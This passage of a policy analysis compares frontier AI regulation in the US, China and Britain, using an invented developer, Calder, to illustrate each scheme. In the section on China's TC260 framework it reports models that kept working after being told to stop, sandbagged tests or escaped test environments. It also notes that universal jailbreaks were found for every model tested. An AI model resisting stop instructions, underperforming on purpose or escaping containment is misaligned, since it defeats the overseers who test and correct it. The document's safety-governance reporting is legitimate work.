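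The FTC could use some of the accord's language against a signatory that misled its customers. The companies wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this," whether or not the law required it, and that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a fairly strong case.

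Most of the accord would be much harder to enforce. The companies promised "robust" controls, and a company with weak ones could say it considered them robust. The FTC would also have to connect the broken promise to consumers, but the people at greatest risk from a biological weapon may never have used the product. A first case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, and the company is fined only if it then violates the order.

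The FTC would also have to be willing to bring a case, and its main AI initiative of 2026 aimed instead to limit state regulation. It can therefore punish a clear lie about the accord but probably cannot make companies carry it out well. California may be able to enforce the accord more directly, because a large developer that writes the four layers into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 is legally required to follow them.

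### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In the accord, the companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A bipartisan bill that would do roughly this was already before the House. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). The two then split up the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the rules on catastrophic risk went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

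The June draft applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead has three tiers of developers, and those in the upper tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
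| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report risks from internal use; register annually |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Undergo continuing review by a licensed verification organization |

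OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about five times the top tier's spending threshold. The middle tier would include some well-funded startups that are exempt from California's main duties because they earn less than $500 million a year. But a developer would need a framework only if it met both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that raised $5 billion and had no revenue would not need one.

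A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the law and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising the 10^26 threshold would help if ordinary models outgrew it, but the official could not respond to more efficient training that produced dangerous models below it by lowering it.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, a major difference from the state laws. California can only make Calder run the trial it promised, while federal rules could require an adequate trial from the start.

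### Two kinds of outside review

The annual audit for large developers would check whether a company had followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The developer would have to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

The verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough. They would need a federal license. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organization would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan.

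Their standard would be "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This definition sets no upper limit on the risk. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could argue that this was worth a substantial chance of disaster, and the reviewer would have to compare two very uncertain estimates.

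Developers would choose and pay their own verification organization, which would give it a reason to be lenient. The government could counter this by revoking the organization's license, for example if models the organization had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organization only if its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury.

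If these reviews had been in place during the dispute over METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company could still have redacted trade secrets from the public report, but it would have had to give federal officials the full version on request. The Under Secretary could also have reviewed whether the redactions went too far.

### Incidents and fines

The bill would give all frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York and Illinois. It defines these incidents much more broadly than California does. They would include any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt, and any "loss of control" of a model.

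The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that breaks into another company's computers while following its instructions too zealously. A vague definition can delay a law for years. In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that there is still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

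Most violations could cost up to $1 million, the same as a first violation in the three states. But each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe up to $60 million.

### How the government could halt a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines much as California does. No federal official clearly has this power now.

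Suppose the Secretary serves Calder with a provisional order on March 1. Officials would normally have to warn Calder first and let it fix the problem, but they could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. Calder would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would expire by April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings.

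Calder could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it ordinarily could not challenge the provisional order before then. A mistaken provisional order might therefore keep a model offline for a month and a half without review by a judge. The penalties for disobeying are fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for willful violations.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so Calder could not avoid it by distilling the banned model into a new one. Copies that users had already downloaded would be much harder to control, although the order would bind anyone who knew of it and worked with Calder to get around it.

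The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In part, this would protect developers. When the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users in June, it did not have to set an end date or explain how Anthropic could get the controls lifted. The new procedure would require both. But officials could still use export controls if they cited a different ground, such as a threat to national security that fell short of a catastrophe.

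### Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's blueprint

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a bill of its own. Under the bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

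The main difference is that the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend its development, release or internal use. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, since it lost its two newest products for almost three weeks under an order that no judge had approved. A judge would also protect other developers from an administration that wanted to punish them. Going to court would cause some delay, although courts can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is clear. The evidence may well be unclear in a new field, and a judge would have to weigh conflicting expert testimony while the model remained in use.

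Anthropic's draft may cover more startups than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy paper behind the draft would apply to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A company with no sales could therefore be covered because of its research spending. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, unlike the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

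Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It is also weaker than the law Amodei proposed in November, because a judge under the October draft could halt a model only once the danger was imminent, not merely because the model had crossed a capability threshold.

OpenAI's blueprint focuses on testing and would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate a model before release, a step that is now voluntary. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the center's staff and equipment. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given the center $300 million over three years, about ten times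 its current funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

### Blocked bills in the Senate

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, sponsored by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed in the Senate on the day of the accord. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, so the failure does not show how many senators supported it.

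Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried the same procedure for a bill requiring a "kill switch" in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. Developers, not the government, would have decided when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that doctors might have to build such a switch into software for analyzing prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's concern about the bill's breadth was valid, but lawmakers could address it by limiting the requirement to frontier models.

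Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had been negotiating a separate safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had stopped. Cruz said the committee could not consider the bill before the November election.

### From a moratorium to a floor

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has caused much of the difficulty. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but its first major attempt to do so for AI failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

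Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws that conflicted with federal policy, and the FTC was to explain when federal consumer law overrode state laws. Both agencies missed their March 2026 deadlines, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

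In the explanation it proposed in July, the FTC argued that a law like Colorado's, which regulated AI in important decisions, was invalid where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and an agency's policy statement does not bind the courts. In May, before any court had ruled on its law, Colorado replaced it with a milder one.

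Political pressure worked faster than litigation. In February, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

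On March 20, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The proposal, as outlined in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), includes preemption of state laws but no new regulatory bodies. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, concluded that preemption would still require a compromise between the parties.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan offered a draft federal framework that would have blocked state laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. Business software and technology trade groups supported it, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as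 the basis for productive dialogue." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban. Under Section 9(b), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, although a state might argue that obligations already in force are not "new."

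Even this narrower ban has problems. It has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. It also protects everyone who builds or owns an AI model, whereas the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a smaller model proved unusually good at designing weapons, the FRONTIER Act would not require its developer to disclose or audit that risk, and states could not require it either.

The third problem is that states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, because it sets no later date for Section 9(b). Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, and the government would have six months to set up incident reporting. California could therefore lose rules already in force before their replacements began.

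On November 19, Trahan proposed turning Section 9(b) into "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. Trahan has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text will need a clear way to compare state and federal laws. For example, California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, but California protects whistleblowers. If courts compared each requirement separately, the state could keep its whistleblower protections and lose only its deadline. The outcome would be much less predictable if courts compared whole laws.

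The election has strengthened Trahan's position, because Democrats will control the House from January. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a combined vote on the package in December. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends will have to start again in the new one.

### One national rule or state authority

Catastrophic risk is a natural subject for federal law because developers offer the same model across the country, and a biological attack or an escaped model would not stop at a state border. The federal government also has classified intelligence, scientists who test models, and relations with foreign governments, none of which a state can easily reproduce. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle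 catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Companies also make an argument about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do so. Such conflicts are a real problem for companies in general, but the three frontier laws do not conflict in that way. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is weak evidence about the cost of the frontier laws.

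Three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none, and the federal bills borrow heavily from the states' work. States can also change a law quickly when it fails. Fiefia said of a three-year federal ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that she would like strong federal legislation but that states must be able to pass laws until it exists. Anthropic took a similar position in June.

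For catastrophic risk, a federal law would be better than three state laws if it were at least as strict and if state rules stayed in force until the federal ones began. The FRONTIER Act is mostly as strict, since it adds minimum standards, licensed reviewers and a power to halt models. As introduced, however, it would let state rules lapse before the federal ones began. Floor preemption would fix this if it kept each state rule in force until an equally strong federal rule applied.

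The trade groups mainly object to a floor because states could keep adding requirements, leaving companies with different rules in different places. A high federal minimum reduces that risk because it gives states less reason to go beyond it. Companies that want nearly uniform rules could get them by supporting a strict federal law, but Trump has asked for a minimally burdensome one, and any bill would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

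## China's registration rules and voluntary commitments

China began to regulate generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) in August 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act or any US state passed a frontier AI law. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it, file with the government and keep monitoring its answers. The tests mostly concern political and social content. China has relied on guidance and voluntary promises to address the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although two ministries proposed binding export controls in October 2026.

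### Filing a service before launch

Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those that reach users through other companies' software. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Calder, the invented developer, could therefore train a model in Shanghai and use it for its own research without filing anything.

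The strictest duties apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The phrase is vague, but it clearly covers a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people. Providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. They are also legally responsible for what their models generate, and must remove any illegal content they find, retrain the model and report the problem. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation, and have a foreign service blocked.

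In 2023 China's filing process worked much like licensing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, though companies still have to run and submit a long series of tests. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by October 31, 2026. Another 955 applications or features had completed registration, a lighter process for products that use a model already on file.

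Police also inspected AI companies across China in 2026 and found problems with the sourcing, labeling or use of training data at more than 60% of them. They also found more than 200 services without the cybersecurity protections that the law requires. One leading developer had left the training of its outside data labelers entirely to suppliers.

Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its files, so that platforms can recognize it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific new duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025.

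### What the tests measure

The details of the security assessment are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among its drafters. The standard is formally only recommended, but it is meant to support the filing process, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

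| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
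| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance | 20 |

A company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of risk and updates them every month. It draws at least 1,000 at random, puts them to the model and has people check the answers. It also checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions automatically. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The company has to test the model's original answers, before any separate filter changes them.

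Another test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The company draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It then draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Otherwise, a company could pass by making its model refuse to discuss China at all.

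None of the 31 types specifically covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though testers could count some dangerous answers under broader headings, such as promoting terrorism or harming someone's health. But under the standard, models are tested with their refusals in place, whereas Calder switched them off for its biological trial. A model with the same knowledge as Calder's could therefore pass the Chinese test by refusing to share it.

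The 90% pass mark also applies to the combined score across all the risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concerned terrorism, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 50 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable.

### Guidance on severe risks

Chinese officials have written about the most severe dangers in detail, but in documents that impose no penalties. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, prepares under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, warned that people could misuse AI's knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI could escape human control.

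A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) added examples from recent industry reports of models that had kept working after users told them to stop, deliberately done worse on tests, or broken out of test environments into real outside systems. TC260 also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. Its idea of AI safety is broader than that of most Western developers and includes the risk of foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips and software.

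An appendix to the framework covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. It recommends that organizations give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for risky actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* compares these recommendations to personnel management. China has already issued a separate technical document on agents' identities. Chinese guidance usually gains force this way, as the framework informs national standards, which lead to more detailed rules for each industry.

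The industry's own promises are less specific. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and other companies signed safety commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, try to provoke dangerous behavior in their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Companies in Seoul had promised seven months earlier to set capability thresholds and withhold any model that crossed one, but the December commitments include neither promise.

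The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. Two research organizations, the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI, published it in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. When the laboratory tested recent models, it found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Developers are not required to follow the framework or act on the test results.

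Official testing has concentrated on more ordinary problems. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began in July to build a safety benchmark for large models. The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

### What Chinese developers publish

Very little public information exists about how the largest Chinese developers handle severe risks. When the Future of Life Institute graded Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek in July 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published a safety framework. The institute did not grade Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

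Published safety test results are also rare. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine companies, including these four developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of the models had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch.

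The 3.6% figure probably overstates the gap. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and also released it in nine smaller sizes would therefore score 10%. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety. Missing results also don't mean that companies skipped testing, since a chatbot provider has to test its model to file, and the government may see results that the public doesn't.

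DeepSeek has published a general description of its methods, which says that it evaluates its models for safety, tests them with simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk. The description does not include results for any particular model. Z.ai took a more concrete step in August 2026. Before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 system, it carried out security reviews and alerted organizations to flaws in their software, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

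### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. This has helped the companies win users around the world, but it also lets others run the models outside China's filing system. The interim measures cover a chatbot that DeepSeek offers in China but not a copy of the same model on a server in Brazil, where the operator does not have to file, label the output or watch for misuse.

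Users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot send a correction to every copy, a problem TC260 acknowledges. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Even if DeepSeek had filed every service correctly, the filings would not have given Chinese regulators any control over those copies.

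Foreign rules do not fill the gap. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no released Chinese model had reached that level by October 20, according to estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold, but recalling a model from the EU market would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The US federal review reportedly excludes foreign models.

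Chinese models have such low compute totals partly because of a design called a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a small part of its network for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, an Alibaba model, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but as its name indicates, it uses only 95 billion at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count toward the compute formula:

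6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

If the model used all its parameters for every token, the total would be about 5.8 × 10^26, well above the American threshold. The design lets a developer with few chips build a very large and capable model with relatively little compute, so a compute threshold can make that model look less powerful than it is.

### The export controls proposed in October

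On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. The draft would ban some exports and require a license for others. The public had until November 15 to comment, and the final rules had not appeared by November 20, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

One proposed ban covers AI that is very good at writing malicious code and evading cyber defenses, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says the ban also covers the ability to escape from secure test environments and to self-replicate. Western safety frameworks test for similar abilities. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data," China's most sensitive data category.

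The draft would require a license to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights and source code. A model would qualify as leading if it had used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The parameter threshold covers mixture-of-experts models that a compute threshold would miss, though a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. It is much harder to predict which models would meet the top-ten criterion, because the draft does not name a ranking and existing rankings often differ.

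The rules for these leading models would depend on how each model reached users abroad (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026; Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

| How a model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | No export license needed |
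| On foreign servers that the developer owns | May qualify for an automatic license |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export license needed |
| Weights published for anyone to download | Automatic license |

The Commerce Ministry cited safety as a reason for the controls and said that AI must remain under human control. But the treatment of open models is odd for a safety measure. A developer that offers its model through a website can monitor users and cut off a hacker, so it makes sense to leave that route open. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, yet it would get its license automatically. Colville's main question is whether automatic licensing will be a formality or a new way to control open models. The easy terms suggest that the ministry also wants Chinese models to keep spreading.

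The draft also gives companies a reason to publish very large models before the rules take effect. It excludes technology that is already public, as the official announcement in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) specifies, so a developer that publishes early could avoid the license.

One part of the plan took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must now register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, even if the transfer had already begun. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22.

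### Can Beijing act faster than Western governments?

Sheehan thinks China has built the infrastructure to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks "about as smoothly as a country can." Its regulators already know which services exist, receive developers' test results and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. They could respond to a new danger by adding it to the required tests. American officials, by contrast, had to build a review process after Mythos appeared.

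Recent events support Sheehan. The European Commission waited two years for its enforcement powers under the AI Act, while China's export registration took effect on the day the ministries announced it. Chinese companies also responded before the export ban was final. In November, Tencent and Moonshot released models that were less capable of cyberattacks, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons too, since a company can charge more easily for a model that customers cannot download.

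In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent startup that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. The new rules would let it handle similar cases through export licenses.

But China has used most of this power to control content. Sheehan says the work of complying with its AI rules is overwhelmingly about political and social material. The police inspections also found that most operators had put their security resources into reducing inappropriate answers. Companies have prepared for the tests they have to pass, which do not measure whether a model can help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A model that a company uses only internally does not need to pass them.

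The proposed export ban would be stricter, but it would not stop a company from developing a dangerous model or using it in China. To prevent that, the government would need to add capability tests to its domestic rules. TC260 is well placed to write them because it is responsible for both the filing standard and the framework that describes the dangers. It may have little time to do so, because a co-founder of Zhipu predicted in 2026 that China would have a model comparable to Mythos by the end of the year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expected one by February 2027. Under the current standard, such a model could pass every content test without anyone measuring how well it can hack.

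## Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain, South Korea and Japan regulate frontier AI more lightly than the EU does. Britain has no frontier AI law, but it has built a large government team that tests models. South Korea's law imposes safety duties but carries only very small fines, and Japan's law has no penalties.

The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies. Even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Regulation in all three countries therefore depends on what their governments can do when a foreign developer refuses to cooperate. Suppose Calder, the fictional developer whose model more than doubled novices' success in a biological trial, is based in California and won't show the results to anyone.

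### How Britain's AI Security Institute gets models

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023. At the Bletchley summit that month, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to "deepen access" to their models, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Access came slowly at first, but by December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 systems.

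Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act without human direction, and influence people's opinions. They also try to bypass the models' safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that staff do this work before and after release, and that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they can fix weaknesses before the public gets the model.

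Companies can also decline to work with the institute. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights stressed in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the arrangement is voluntary and the institute has no statutory power. British regulators don't have the power to test AI systems before release either, or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks.

Once a model is public, the institute can use it as any customer would, or download the weights if the developer has published them. But the public version of a closed model usually refuses dangerous requests, and an outside tester would need the developer's help to switch off those refusals, as Calder did for its own trial.

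The AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with the government and the companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes regular reports on trends and some evaluations of individual models. The public learns more from these than from the classified American review, but still cannot see everything the institute has told a developer before a release.

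### What the tests have found

One of the most worrying findings from Britain's AISI is that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The ratio alone does not show how dangerous the models are. A rise from 2% to 10% would matter much less than a rise from 15% to 75%, and someone would still have to carry out the plan. But AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory work. None of the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 had run such a trial on the flagship model being assessed.

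In cybersecurity, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

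The institute also tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The model performed better when testers gave it more computing power, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A single score may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. Because the testers gave the model explicit instructions and access under controlled conditions, the result is better evidence about misuse than about what Mythos would do unprompted.

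Safeguards have improved too. Between two generations of models, the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak," a general way around a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Yet the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. Several hours of skilled work will deter a casual user, but one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with thousands. The institute saw less progress in protecting models with downloadable weights.

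In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Access without a legal right

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has asked developers for much more than occasional tests. In September his office said Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that officials had also threatened to legislate to make developers transparent.

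By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, despite earlier reports that the White House wanted British testers to wait for its own review. The threat of a law may have helped it get access, but the institute may have received the models simply because the American reviews had ended.

Depending on voluntary access can also affect foreign policy. In September, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Britain did not sign it. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, suggested that Britain's special access to American models was part of the reason the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington. He urged it to sign anyway, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. If Jones is right, the government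 has to be careful about what else it asks for, because it could lose the institute's access at any time.

If Calder refused to cooperate today, the institute could test the public version of its model and warn ministers, companies and the public. The government could ask Washington for help, but it could not demand Calder's trial results, obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or delay the launch. Its strongest threat would be a new law, which would almost certainly come too late to apply to that model.

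### Two committees ask for a law

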